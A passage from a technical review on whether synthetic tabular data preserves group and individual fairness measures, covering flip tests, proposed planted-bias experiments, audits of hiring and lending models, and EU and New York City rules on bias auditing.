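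Golob and colleagues describe privacy and fairness as nearly independent. After they cut the illegitimate paths, the average gap was between 0.09 and 0.13 at every privacy setting. But they had already reduced those gaps, and the COMPAS figures show that noise can matter a great deal before any correction. Noise can also remove a gap by erasing the variation in outcomes. One of their private adversarial networks gave everybody the same outcome in 168 of 360 runs.

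There is less evidence about language models. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) examines seven representative methods for generating tables and finds that only two have been evaluated for fairness. It recommends reporting group metrics whenever a model trained on synthetic data is tested on real people, and warns that more diverse records do not necessarily make models fairer.

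### Conditions for each result

The table lists the conditions under which group metrics were preserved, shrank, grew or reversed. Gaps are sizes without signs unless the direction changed.

| Result | What the study measured | Conditions | Real and synthetic values | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Recorded outcomes | Marginal-based generator that fits S and Y closely (MWEM PGM on Adult) | 0.194 and 0.187 | Pereira and colleagues |
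| Preserved | Model trained on synthetic data | Marginal-based generators and only five columns (COMPAS) | 0.205 and 0.182 to 0.218 | Pereira and colleagues |
| Preserved | Existing model | Real combinations of inputs, with only the protected attribute estimated (COMPAS by race) | Disparate impact ratios within 0.06 | Ramineni and colleagues |
| Shrank | Existing model | Inputs built from a tree of pairs (Adult, random forest) | 0.1933 and 0.0114 | Yuan and Wang |
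| Shrank | Recorded outcomes | Private adversarial network that removed most high earners (PATE-CTGAN on Adult) | 0.194 and 0.002 | Pereira and colleagues |
| Shrank | Model trained on synthetic data | Marginal-based generator that lost relationships in a wider table (MST on Adult) | 0.189 and 0.083 | Pereira and colleagues |
| Grew | Model trained on synthetic data | Private adversarial network that removed high-earning women (DP-GAN on Adult) | 0.189 and 0.346 | Pereira and colleagues |
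| Grew | Model trained on synthetic data | Records corrected for bias before synthesis (MST on "fair" COMPAS) | 0.025 and 0.185 | Pereira and colleagues |
| Grew | Existing model, true positive rates | Synthetic outcomes with little apparent connection to the model's predictions (COMPAS) | 0.018 and 0.083 | Yuan and Wang |
| Grew | Model trained on synthetic data, true positive rates | Adversarial network and almost no gap in the original (cardiovascular data) | Close to 0, and larger | Bhanot and colleagues |
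| Reversed | Model trained on synthetic data | Training data so poor that the model was guessing (DP-GAN on COMPAS) | −0.205 and +0.072 | Pereira and colleagues |
| Reversed | Model trained on synthetic data, predictive parity | Small ethnic groups and naive Bayes classifiers (heart data) | Advantage for Asian patients, then for Black patients | Alattal and colleagues |

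## Experiments on individual-level measures

No published study appears to report consistency, situation testing or an entropy index for both a real table and a synthetic copy of it. The closest is one experiment that used a flip test, and all the other evidence is indirect. The experiment's result does not fit the claim that synthetic data keep group bias and lose individual bias, because with two of its three generators the group gap shrank and the individual-level score roughly doubled.

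### A flip test on hospital data

In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether a patient would stay in hospital for more than four days. They used hospital records from MIMIC-IV, with race recorded as white or Black. They trained one XGBoost model on real records and others on the output of three generators, DECAF, CLLM and FairTabGen, then tested them all on real patients and repeated everything five times. DECAF is the causal adversarial network from the earlier experiments, while CLLM and FairTabGen use a language model to generate new rows. FairTabGen gave GPT-4o only 200 of the 418,640 real records.

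Their flip score is the average size of the change in a patient's prediction when only the recorded race changes:

| Training data | AUC | Flip score | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.851 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| DECAF | 0.816 | 0.097 | 0.012 |
| CLLM | 0.639 | 0.081 | 0.024 |
| FairTabGen | 0.644 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

Neither measure was preserved. If the margins that Nagesh and colleagues report are standard deviations over the five runs, two runs on real data would usually differ by less than 0.008 in flip score and 0.036 in parity gap. All six synthetic values differ from the corresponding real values by more than these amounts.

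The flip score has no sign, so effects that favour different races add up in it but cancel out in the parity gap. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions. A model trained on a poor synthetic copy could pick up accidental links between race and length of stay, some favouring white patients and some favouring Black patients. That would produce DECAF's small gap and high flip score, although the experiment does not test this.

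The choice of model matters about as much as the choice of data. On the real records, the flip score was 0.07 for a random forest, 0.04 for XGBoost and 0.00 for both logistic regression and a support vector machine. The support vector machine still had a parity gap of 0.05, which must have come through columns other than race. With that model there would have been no flip score to preserve, so the experiment might have had a different result.

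FairTabGen's low scores also need careful interpretation. FairTabGen prompts GPT-4o to mirror the causal fairness of the examples, but Nagesh and colleagues then treat a lower score as better. A table that cuts the flip score by 40% has failed to preserve the original data's bias. The model trained on it was also much weaker. Its recall was 0.97, so it predicted a long stay for nearly every patient who had one. Its AUC was only 0.64, so it must also have predicted a long stay for at least a third of the patients who did not have one. Giving most people the same prediction can lower the flip score, because fewer predictions are left to flip.

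### Generators that aim to remove unfairness

Several generators are built around causal or individual definitions of fairness. They are designed to remove unfairness, so their evaluations mostly measure how much remains rather than whether the synthetic table matches the original.

DECAF gives each column its own small network, which takes as input only that column's direct causes in a graph that the modeller supplies. To cut the link from sex to approval, it keeps the trained network unchanged but gives it a randomly drawn sex instead of the applicant's own. The Northgate branch, for example, approved 90% of men and 30% of women. After the cut, the conditional gap there falls from 0.6 to 0, and each synthetic applicant has a 60% chance of approval if men and women are equally common.

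The cut also makes decisions about individuals less consistent. The probability that two men at Northgate get different decisions rises from 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 to 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The generator has replaced discrimination with erratic treatment, but a fairness score based on gaps would be perfect.

Golob and colleagues applied these cuts to nine generators, but all their fairness measures compare groups. They recorded conditional parity, which compares groups after allowing for some legitimate differences and so is the measure closest to a conditional gap. They say their conclusions hold for it too, but give figures only for the parity gap. Their runs without cuts would be the right ones for testing fidelity, because in those runs the generator is meant to copy the original data. Nobody has yet calculated individual-level scores for them.

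CFGAN, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019, has two generators. One imitates the real data, and the other imitates the data that would result from an intervention that set everyone's protected attribute. Training pushes the causal effect of that attribute towards zero. A low effect in CFGAN's output therefore shows that the training worked, but it is little evidence of how an ordinary generator, trained without a fairness objective, affects unfairness in the data.

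It is also hard to separate deliberate removal of bias from inaccuracy. Even without cuts, DECAF's average total variation distance over pairs of columns was 0.60 on Adult in Golob and colleagues' experiments, compared with 0.05 for MST. *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (2025), which judges fairness by group measures, reports that models trained on DECAF's version of one dataset had an AUC of 0.51, compared with 0.62 for real data, which CTGAN matched. On another dataset, the AUC was 0.71 for DECAF and 0.84 for real data. Data this inaccurate would lose individual-level bias along with many other patterns.

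Broader audits also don't measure whether synthetic data preserves the bias in the real data. *Auditing and Generating Synthetic Data with Controllable Trust Trade-offs* (Belgodere, Dognin and colleagues, 2023) combines bias in the synthetic data and bias in predictions into one fairness index between 0 and 1, where higher is fairer. On a set of intensive-care records, the real data had the lowest index, and the paper counts the synthetic data's higher score as an improvement. A hospital that wanted to study its own discrimination would have to count this difference from the real data as an error.

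### Flip tests on generated records

Researchers have used CTGAN and TVAE to generate records for individual-level fairness tests. In *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025) look for the people whose predictions change most when their race or sex changes. They flip the protected attribute in every test record, keep the largest effects, and fit an extreme value distribution, the kind used for rare events such as record temperatures. The fitted curve gives the worst effect to expect in, say, the next 2,000 predictions.

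The average effects of changing a person's race were much smaller than the effects on the most affected people. For a neural network trained on Adult, changing race from white to Black lowered the predicted chance of a high income by 0.04 on average, and changing it from Black to white raised it by 0.03. Among the most affected people, the expected increase was 0.15 for white people and 0.28 for Black people.

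Monjezi and colleagues then applied a common method of reducing group bias. The average gap in error rates between the two groups fell from 0.05 to 0.02, but the worst effect of race expected in 2,000 predictions rose from 0.16 to 0.95 for white people and from 0.47 to 0.81 for Black people. Across all their experiments, methods that target averages made the worst case significantly worse about 35% of the time. A group metric can therefore improve while some individuals' predictions become far more dependent on race. A generator that reproduces the group metric correctly could hide a similar change.

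The study does not show whether flip effects survive synthesis, because it never compares them on real and synthetic records. It adds synthetic rows only when a group has too few real people to fit the curve. For the neural network, it adds 1,000 synthetic men to about 300 real ones in German Credit, and 1,000 synthetic people of each sex to a heart-disease dataset with about 100 men and 200 women. CTGAN also performed poorly on these small datasets. Training a model on CTGAN records instead of real ones lowered F1, a measure of accuracy, by 0.20 on German Credit and 0.16 on the heart data, but only 0.03 on Adult. With TVAE records, F1 did not drop on German Credit and dropped by 0.09 on the heart data.

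A simple extension would be to run the same flip test separately on the real and synthetic rows. Because the model stays fixed, any difference in results would come from the data. The synthetic data could preserve the average effect even if the generator got many details wrong. The largest effects are less likely to be preserved because they depend on a few unusual people, whom most generators cover poorly.

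### Decisions that depend on the draw

The same real data can produce many different synthetic tables. Two models trained on different tables might each approve 60 of the same 100 men and 40 of the same 100 women, which gives a parity gap of 0.2 both times. Yet the models could make the same decision for as few as 20 of the men and 20 of the women. The decisions for the other 160 people would then depend on which table the lender used.

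Research on ordinary models suggests that this concern is real. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) treats a trained model as the random result of drawing a training set, and examines how much each person's prediction varies from one draw to the next. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) tests the idea on simulated data, where the true rate at which models disagree about each person was known. Varying the models while keeping the same training set seriously underestimated that rate.

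Privacy noise is another source of variation. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) trained private models repeatedly on the same records, including lending and healthcare data, changing only the random seed, and measured how often the models disagreed about the same person. In those experiments the noise was added while training the model. A private generator also adds noise, so the predictions of a model trained on its output would also vary with the seed.

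*Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) shows that treating one synthetic table as if it were real gives poor estimates of uncertainty, because this ignores errors in the generator. It proposes training several generators and using a table from each. Drawing many tables from one generator is not enough, since they all share its errors. Yuan and Wang, for example, drew 100 tables for each dataset but fitted the generator only once, so the spread of their results leaves out the variation from refitting.

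This kind of arbitrariness differs from the bias in the original table. A lender's past decisions and a model trained on any one synthetic copy may each be consistent. The unfairness is that an applicant would have got a different answer if the data holder had used another seed, and no individual-level score calculated on one table can detect this.

### Group scores that say little about individuals

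*Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether group and individual scores move together in recommender systems, which suggest films, jobs or music. If they always did, the many experiments on group metrics would also show what happens to individual-level bias. The study tested four language models with two kinds of prompt on three real datasets and scored each user's recommendations from 0 to 1. It measured inequality in these scores with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well and approaches 1 when a few people have all the benefit.

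For film recommendations from the model GLM-4-9B, the Gini index was 0.130 between 12 groups defined by sex, age and occupation, but 0.705 between individual users. Rampisela and colleagues conclude that a system can be fair to groups and very unfair to individuals. No individual measure ranked the eight systems in the same order as any group measure on all three datasets, so choosing a system by its group score could easily mean missing the one that treated individuals most equally.

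Arithmetic explains part of the contrast between the group and individual measures. Only 38% of users got at least one suitable film. The other 62% scored zero, so the individual Gini index had to be at least 0.62. Averaging scores within groups also hides variation between individuals, however the groups are chosen. The standard deviation of users' scores was 0.330, and the median group had 31 members. If users had been assigned to groups at random, the averages of groups that size would have had a standard deviation of 0.330/√31, or about 0.06. The actual standard deviation between groups was 0.055, so the groups differed about as much as random ones would. Most of the inequality between individuals was therefore unrelated to sex, age or occupation.

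The study also defines individual fairness as equal quality for everybody, whether or not the users are similar. A person with unusual tastes may be harder to serve, and the index counts that as unfairness. The results do not show hidden discrimination, but they do show that the same group score can occur with very different distributions across individuals. A synthetic table can therefore match the group score without matching the distribution.

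### Scores that barely respond

An individual-level score may stay the same after synthesis because the bias was preserved or because the score hardly responds to anything. In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) calculated 30 fairness metrics on seven real datasets before and after applying methods that reduce bias, with 25 repetitions. One method, reweighing, gives some training records more weight so that group and outcome become unrelated.

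These are the median results for a logistic regression, with the sign of the parity gap removed:

| Data | Parity gap, before | Parity gap, after reweighing | Entropy index, before | Entropy index, after reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.264 | 0.049 | 0.193 | 0.189 |
| Heart disease | 0.356 | 0.289 | 0.091 | 0.087 |
| German Credit | 0.164 | 0 | 0.076 | 0.071 |

On COMPAS, the gap fell by 81% and the entropy index by 2%. Majumder and colleagues call the entropy measures insensitive and say a fairness analysis may leave them out.

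The formula explains why the index moves so little. When benefits are defined by what each person deserved, as Speicher and colleagues proposed, the index equals half the error rate if the two kinds of error are equally common and α is 2. It depends on how many errors the model makes, not on who they affect. On COMPAS, reweighing mainly changed which kind of error each group suffered. Among people who did not reoffend, the gap between the two groups in unfavourable predictions fell from 0.273 to 0.004, but the gap in overall error rates was small both before reweighing (0.033) and after (0.016). A generator could erase or reverse a bias in the same way with little effect on the index.

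Reweighing did not change consistency, which stayed at 0.568 on COMPAS, 0.804 on the heart data and 0.632 on German Credit. The score could not have changed, because reweighing leaves every person's attributes and outcome as they were, and the formula for consistency does not use weights. The printed table seems to label this row as a different metric, but the values fit only consistency.

A small change can still be detectable. Over the 25 repetitions on COMPAS, the middle half of the entropy values spanned only 0.001 before reweighing, so a change of 0.004 is large by comparison. After reweighing, the span was 0.012, so the same change looks like noise. Researchers should therefore compare how much a score changes in response to a known change in bias with how much it varies between random samples. If removing all the discrimination from a real table would leave the score within that variation,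 a matching score in a synthetic table is not evidence that the discrimination survived.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Real decisions come with no record of how much discrimination they contain, so researchers would have to plant bias to know its amount. *Synthetic Data for Social Good* (2017) proposed creating deliberately biased data, including clusters of similar people, to test methods against violations of group and individual fairness. Castiglione and colleagues built such data by merging pairs of real datasets, taking the outcome from one and the protected attribute from the other. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how strongly the two were related. Because they had designed the process, they could calculate the true unfairness for every record. Neither project tested whether a generator could reproduce the planted bias.

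To test that, researchers could take a real table of 80,000 applicants, half of them women, keep all the attributes, and replace the decisions with those of five invented lenders. Each lender approves half of all applicants:

| Lender | Rule | Parity gap | Average size of the conditional gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Approves everyone above a cut-off score | 0 | 0 | Close to 1 |
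| Erratic | Approves at random | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uniform | Approves 53% of men and 47% of women everywhere | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Local | Approves 80% of men and 20% of women in one tenth of the table, and 50% of both elsewhere | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Offsetting | Approves 68% of men and 32% of women in one half of the table, and 38% of men and 62% of women in the other | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

The figures assume that men and women are equally common in every part of the table, that the strict lender's scores have the same distribution for both sexes, and that consistency uses neighbours of either sex. An easy version of the test could use single categories, such as one occupation, as the parts, and a harder version could use combinations of three or four columns.

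The last three lenders have the same parity gap, so a generator that copied only this gap would make them indistinguishable. Consistency cannot distinguish them either, even in the real table, and neither can the entropy index with approval as the benefit, which is 0.5 for all five lenders. The researchers would learn this before running any generator. They should use consistency only to distinguish the strict lender from the erratic one, and rely on conditional gaps and situation testing to detect discrimination.

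Next, they would split the table at random into two halves of 40,000, fit each generator to the first half, and draw 40,000 synthetic rows. The tables need to be the same size because consistency changes with the number of records. They would compare the synthetic table with the held-out second half, and the two real halves with each other. Repeating this for many splits would show how much each metric varies between real samples. When measuring distances between people, they should scale each column the same way in every table. Otherwise, a generator that narrowed the range of incomes would change who counts as a neighbour.

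Halves of this size are large enough to detect changes in the gaps. For the uniform lender, the parity gaps of the two real halves would differ by less than about 0.014 in 95% of splits. In the local lender's biased tenth, with about 2,000 men and 2,000 women in each half, the conditional gaps would differ by less than about 0.035, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 would be obvious. If the biased part were only 1% of the table, the allowed difference would be about 0.11, and the experiment could still detect the loss of a quarter of the gap in most runs.

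Even a perfect generator would fail this comparison more often than a second real sample, because its table contains sampling error from both the half it learned from and the rows it drew. The difference between its table and the second half has 1.5 times the variance of the difference between the two real halves, so it would fall outside the 95% range about 11% of the time instead of 5%. The experiment should include a reference copy of 40,000 rows drawn from the first half with replacement. This copy provides no privacy, but its score is the best that can be expected from a generator.

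The generators should include some that can represent the planted patterns and some that cannot, as in Andrey and colleagues' experiments on accuracy. MST, AIM, a Bayesian network, CTGAN, TVAE and a diffusion model would cover the main types, with and without privacy noise where possible. As checks on the experiment, a version with every column shuffled separately should lose all the gaps, and one that measures sex, decision and the relevant part of the table together should keep them. Belgodere and colleagues trained each generator on five different splits. Fitting each generator several times on the same half, and drawing several samples from each fit, would also separate the effect of the generator's seed from that of the final sampling.

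Finally, the researchers would train the same kinds of model on the real and synthetic tables, with sex as an input, and test them on the unseen half. They should report signed and absolute flip effects, the largest effects as well as the average, and how often models from different copies disagree about the same person. This would show whether Nagesh and colleagues' result was specific to one dataset and one kind of model.

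If the claim is right, a generator will keep the parity gap of 0.06 for the last three lenders but lose the local and offsetting gaps. If it keeps the uniform lender's conditional gap and loses the other two, it has lost local differences in treatment, but individual-level bias can survive. If it loses the parity gap as well, the synthetic data is simply a poor copy of the original. If it turns the strict lender into an erratic one, it has added unfairness to individuals that was not in the original data.

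Experiments with planted gaps show which gaps a generator can preserve, but not how often real lenders discriminate in such patterns. The same comparison of halves would also work on real decisions, even if the true amount of bias is unknown, provided the table is large enough to measure the conditional gaps.

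## Auditing a decision system with synthetic records

An auditor can use synthetic records in two ways, and only the first requires the generator to preserve individual-level bias. The first is to look for unfairness in a lender's past decisions. The auditor reads those decisions from the synthetic table, so the audit can't detect any bias that the generator lost. The second is to test a model that is still in use. The auditor takes applicants from the synthetic table, submits them to the model and records its decisions. The table's own decision column can be wrong or missing, because this test doesn't use it.

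Running synthetic applicants through a bank's model can show which branch is biased when the synthetic table can't. Suppose the bank's model uses credit scores, which have the same distribution for men and women. It approves the top 90% of men and the top 30% of women at Northgate, and the top 60% of both at every other branch. A table from the MST generator would at best show a gap of 0.006 between men's and women's approval rates at every branch. But the auditor can delete the decisions from that table, draw 1,000 applicants, and run each one through the model as a man and as a woman. About 10 will be from Northgate, and about 6 of those will get two different decisions, while nobody from another branch will. The auditor can then generate another 1,000 Northgate applicants to measure the effect there more precisely.

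Zaccour and colleagues describe two audits that tested models on invented people. In 2016, Lum and Isaac used police records and a synthetic population to look for racial bias in PredPol, a predictive policing tool. In 2023, the French non-profit La Quadrature du Net rebuilt the family allowance fund's fraud-detection model and tested it on made-up examples of typical claimants.

A live test can reveal little about past decisions unless the organisation kept the old version of its model. It also can't reproduce the judgement of a loan officer who decided a case years ago. To check those decisions for bias, an auditor needs records that preserve any unfairness in them.

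### Testing a live model step by step

The hiring study by Gaebler and colleagues is a good guide to the procedure, although they started from real applications instead of synthetic ones. It has six steps:

1. Collect or generate the base applications, and ignore any decisions attached to them.
2. Remove details that reveal the protected attribute or would contradict a new one. Gaebler and colleagues took out names, titles, pronouns and colleges, and replaced mentions of being a husband, wife, mother or father with fixed placeholders. They also removed the locations of jobs held during college, which might not fit the new college.
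3. Add new signals. They trained a model on 100,000 names from North Carolina's voter file and picked the 20 that most strongly signalled each combination of race and sex. They chose the college at random from three similar Texas universities, so it carried no signal.
4. Check that the model notices the signals. When they asked the language models for each applicant's race and gender, the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time in most cases. Some weaker models refused or gave unusable answers.
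5. Submit every version and compare versions of the same application. Eight versions of one application are not eight independent applicants, so the margin of error must depend mainly on the number of base applications.
6. Repeat the test under other conditions. With GPT-3.5, they reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, and replaced the diverse Texas school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The overall pattern stayed the same.

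For a table of loan applicants, the hard part of steps 2 and 3 is deciding what to do with the columns related to the one being changed.

Changing only the sex of an applicant listed as a husband creates a female husband. The model's training data may contain no such record, so its decision could be arbitrary. Suppose 50 of 1,000 altered records contain contradictions like this, and the model changes its decision for all 50 but for no others. The flip rate would be 5%, although the model makes the same decision for both records in every plausible pair. The flip rate can also understate bias. If the model refuses any application that looks inconsistent and also refused the original, no flip is recorded, even if it would have approved a consistent version with the other sex.

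Changing only the sex column in a record can create a contradiction, such as a woman listed as a "husband". Auditors should therefore report flip rates, the share of decisions that change, separately for plausible and implausible records. They could also change "husband" to "wife", but then either column might have caused a changed decision. Using a placeholder instead avoids the contradiction, although the placeholder itself may affect the decision. Auditors should also check the base records, because a generator that links age to occupation but not to years of experience could produce a 19-year-old with 25 years of experience.

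### Proxies that stay the same

The opposite problem arises when a model uses a proxy for the protected attribute. The lender that approved anyone working at least 35 hours a week passes a flip test, because changing an applicant's sex does not change their hours. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns had little effect on group differences in selection rates in their real applicant pool. Language models could still accurately infer race and gender from the remaining text. Gaebler and colleagues therefore describe the correspondence experiment as typically a conservative measure of disparate impact.

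One remedy is to vary the proxies too. The auditor can change a woman's weekly working hours from 20 to 40 and see whether the decision changes. Judging whether hours are a legitimate reason for the decision requires evidence about repayment, which synthetic records can't provide.

Another test is to compare the model's approval rates for men and women across a realistic population. This requires an accurate generator, because synthetic men and women must differ in hours, income and everything else the model uses just as real applicants do. Measuring the size of a flip effect also requires a realistic population. A single changed decision proves that the model responds to S for that record, but the share of real applicants affected depends on how common such records are.

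### Synthetic candidates at Randstad

Van Els, Graus and Beauxis-Aussalet, in *Improving Fairness Assessments with Synthetic Data*, tried this kind of group comparison on a prototype that ranks job candidates. Graus worked at the Dutch arm of the recruitment company Randstad. The prototype's 111 features did not include age, gender or nationality, so it would have passed a flip test on all three automatically.

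The researchers wanted to compare 24 groups, defined by six age bands, two genders and Dutch or other nationality. For each candidate, they measured the error between the predicted relevance for a job and a "true" score, which was 1 if the candidate had had a successful interview and 0 if the candidate only met the basic requirements. They would suspect discrimination if the average error differed between groups among candidates with the same true score. Some groups were too small for this comparison, so they fitted a Gaussian copula to 43,595 real candidates and generated 521,074 synthetic ones.

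On tests of similarity to the original data, scored from 0 to 1, the synthetic data's numerical columns scored 0.76 but its categorical columns scored only 0.29. Gender, nationality and age band are all categorical, so this weakness may have affected the columns that mattered most. The synthetic data also preserved correlations between the 20 most relevant features well. A logistic regression classifier could not tell the synthetic candidates from real ones at all, but this is weak evidence of quality, since Zhang's shuffled tables did nearly as well on a similar test. Another classifier mistook only 59% of the synthetic candidates for real.

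Privacy protection was also poor, scoring 0 out of 1 for gender and nationality and 0.24 for age. Van Els and colleagues concluded that the method was not yet mature enough for real use.

They also asked whether a significance test is valid when the analyst can generate as many people as the test requires. An ordinary t-test is not. Suppose two groups each have n real candidates, the generator reproduces their average errors exactly, and the analyst draws m synthetic candidates per group. If s is the standard deviation of the errors, the t-test assumes that the difference between the groups has a standard error of

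s × √(2/m)

The actual standard error is

s × √(2/n + 2/m)

because the chance differences in the real sample are still there. In the Randstad data, m was about 12 times n overall. At that ratio, the actual error is √13, or 3.6, times as large as the assumed one. When there is no true difference between the groups, the test would report a significant one 59% of the time instead of 5%. With m equal to n the figure would still be 17%, and with unlimited synthetic candidates it would approach 100%.

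A generator that smooths the data may copy less of the real sample's chance variation, but it introduces errors of its own. Generating more synthetic rows reduces neither, so the standard error has to reflect the size of the real sample and the uncertainty in fitting the generator.

In a flip test, by contrast, each invented applicant provides new evidence about the model, because the auditor runs the model on that applicant and observes the result. A test with 500,000 records can therefore find rare flips that a test with 40,000 would miss. However, the flip rate is not as precise an estimate for real applicants as the number of records might suggest.

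### An auditor who discards the real data

Yuan and Wang propose an arrangement between a data provider, a company that makes models, and an outside auditor that keeps only a synthetic table. In their example, a Florida sheriff's office provides the criminal records, Northpointe makes the COMPAS model, and the news organisation ProPublica is the auditor.

Discarding the real records limits the auditor to investigating what the generator has already measured. By default, the generator measures each column separately, along with a set of column pairs that form a tree. Yuan and Wang left out additional combinations chosen for a particular dataset because an auditor may not know which ones matter. The table shows how this limit would affect some later complaints.

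| Later complaint | Could the auditor examine it with the synthetic table alone? |
|---|---|
| A new model changes its prediction when a defendant's race changes | Yes, if the table has all the model's inputs |
| The new model gives high scores to Black defendants more often | Only if the table preserves how race relates to those inputs |
| It treats young Black women worse than young white women with the same record | Only if the table preserves that combination of columns |
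| In past cases, one court treated similar defendants differently by race | No, unless the generator captured the differences at that court |
| One defendant's score was higher than those of similar white defendants | No, because the defendant and the similar people are not in the table |
| The auditor's earlier finding was an artefact of the synthetic data | No, because checking requires the real records |

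Small groups are particularly hard to audit with synthetic records. Yuan and Wang's COMPAS example has only eight Asian women, and noise strong enough to hide any one of them would badly distort a rate calculated from all eight.

The last complaint is realistic. Northpointe and some academics disputed ProPublica's original analysis, and others could rerun it because the data were public. An auditor with only synthetic records could not defend their findings that way.

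The auditor could reduce the damage by calculating the most important gaps before discarding the real records, and by choosing some combinations of columns for the generator to preserve. The data provider may still have the originals, but the auditor would need the provider's cooperation to use them again, and a provider that is the subject of a complaint may refuse.

### Releasing counts or scores instead of records

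If an auditor only needs to measure a particular gap between groups, the data holder can release the counts needed to calculate it, with noise added for privacy. Zaccour and colleagues compared this with other kinds of access in simulated audits of two models. One predicted which of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted who in New York State had public health insurance. The researchers also made a version of each case with a large racial gap by changing many people's recorded race according to the model's predictions.

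The table shows how often an audit's estimate fell within the 95% interval from the full real data:

| What the auditor received | Insurance, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Parole, large gap | Parole, small gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy counts, ε = 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy counts, ε = 0.05 | 73% | 99% | 63% | 94% |
| 30% of the real records | 64% | 70% | 65% | 72% |
| Real records without the six least important features | Under 1% | 5% | Under 1% | 92% |
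| Synthetic records from CTGAN | Under 1% | 6% | Under 1% | 3% |
| Synthetic records from PrivBayes | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 7% |

In the PrivBayes data, the groups appeared equal whatever the real gap was. Data from CTGAN and two copula-based generators showed some difference between the large-gap and small-gap cases, but all three understated the gaps. The large gaps were artificial and may have been unusually hard to reproduce, but the small gaps were reproduced almost as poorly. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness evaluations. This is sound for group gaps in an existing model's output, which they tested, but it does not rule out flip tests on invented records.

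Noisy counts could in principle be useful in an audit without a synthetic table, because plain counts already have been. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only counts of correct and incorrect predictions by group to investigate a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowances. Its analysis served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

Counts can also preserve a local gap that a generator would lose. Suppose the bank publishes the numbers of men and women approved and refused at each of its 100 branches, after adding the kind of noise that Zaccour and colleagues used, with ε set to 0.5. The noise in each count would have a standard deviation of 2.8. At Northgate, with 100 men and 100 women, this adds an error of only about 0.03 to the gap of 0.6. Each applicant appears in only one count, so the total ε for all 100 branches is still 0.5. However,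 the bank has to know in advance that branches matter, and each further breakdown, such as by occupation, uses more of the privacy budget.

Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, go a step further and release a score for the unfairness itself. The user states a criterion, such as "income should not depend on sex" or "income should not depend on sex among people who work the same hours". The method then calculates how far the real table departs from it and adds noise to the answer. There are three scores:

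- The first measures how strongly the two columns depend on each other. The usual measure, mutual information, can change too much when one record changes, so they replace it with one based on total variation distance.
- The second estimates how many records someone would have to change to make the table meet the criterion.
- The third measures how much the most influential records contribute to the violation.

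Without noise, each score is zero only if the table meets every stated criterion. In the XOR case, where one branch approved only men and the other only women, the criterion for sex alone would score zero, but adding the condition "at the same branch" would give a positive score. An auditor could detect this conditional gap, which a table built from pairs of columns would erase.

The scores cannot be negative, so they don't show which group the unfairness favours. The second and third scores use individual records, but they measure violations of a criterion about groups, not whether similar people got similar decisions. A differentially private score can't identify the people whose records produced it. An auditor investigating one person's complaint still needs controlled access to the real records. The EU's Digital Services Act provides for vetted researchers to get such access, but only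 to data from large online platforms and search engines.

### The European rule on sensitive data

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and religion, but not sex or age. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to use such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved this permission from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. It also extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

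The first condition is that no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively. The organisation must also record why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data would not do. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this as a duty to consider non-sensitive or synthetic data first.

Whether synthetic data would be effective depends on the bias being tested. For a flip test on a live model, invented records may be enough, and an organisation would find it hard to argue that it needs anyone's real ethnicity. The same applies to a recorded gap between ethnic groups if the synthetic table demonstrably preserves it. But if synthesis loses conditional gaps, an organisation looking for them has a good reason to use the real data. The distinction matters legally because EU law defines direct discrimination as treating one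 person less favourably than another in a comparable situation, while group gaps are closer to the evidence used for indirect discrimination.

The condition is also somewhat circular. To show that a synthetic table loses a gap between ethnic groups, someone must compare it with real records that include ethnicity. Fitting the generator also requires those records, and van Els and colleagues point out that data protection law applies to synthetic data models trained on personal data. An organisation could avoid the problem if another body, such as a statistical agency, had already published both the table and the comparison.

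Article 4a also forbids giving other parties access to the sensitive data. Yuan and Wang's arrangement requires giving real ethnicity records to an independent auditor, which an organisation relying on Article 4a probably could not do. The organisation would have to make the synthetic table itself, and the auditor would depend on the organisation's account of what the table preserves.

The wider permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty, but the 2026 regulation postponed it to December 2027 for many systems, including those used in hiring, and to August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law. The digital rights group EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), among several criticisms, that the changes weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data.

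### New York City's hiring rule

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most selected group, with groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

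All of these are group ratios, so a table that had lost all individual-level bias could still satisfy the rule. A tool that selected candidates at random could satisfy it too. A tool that favoured men for half of its jobs and women for the other half could also have a ratio of 1 between the sexes.

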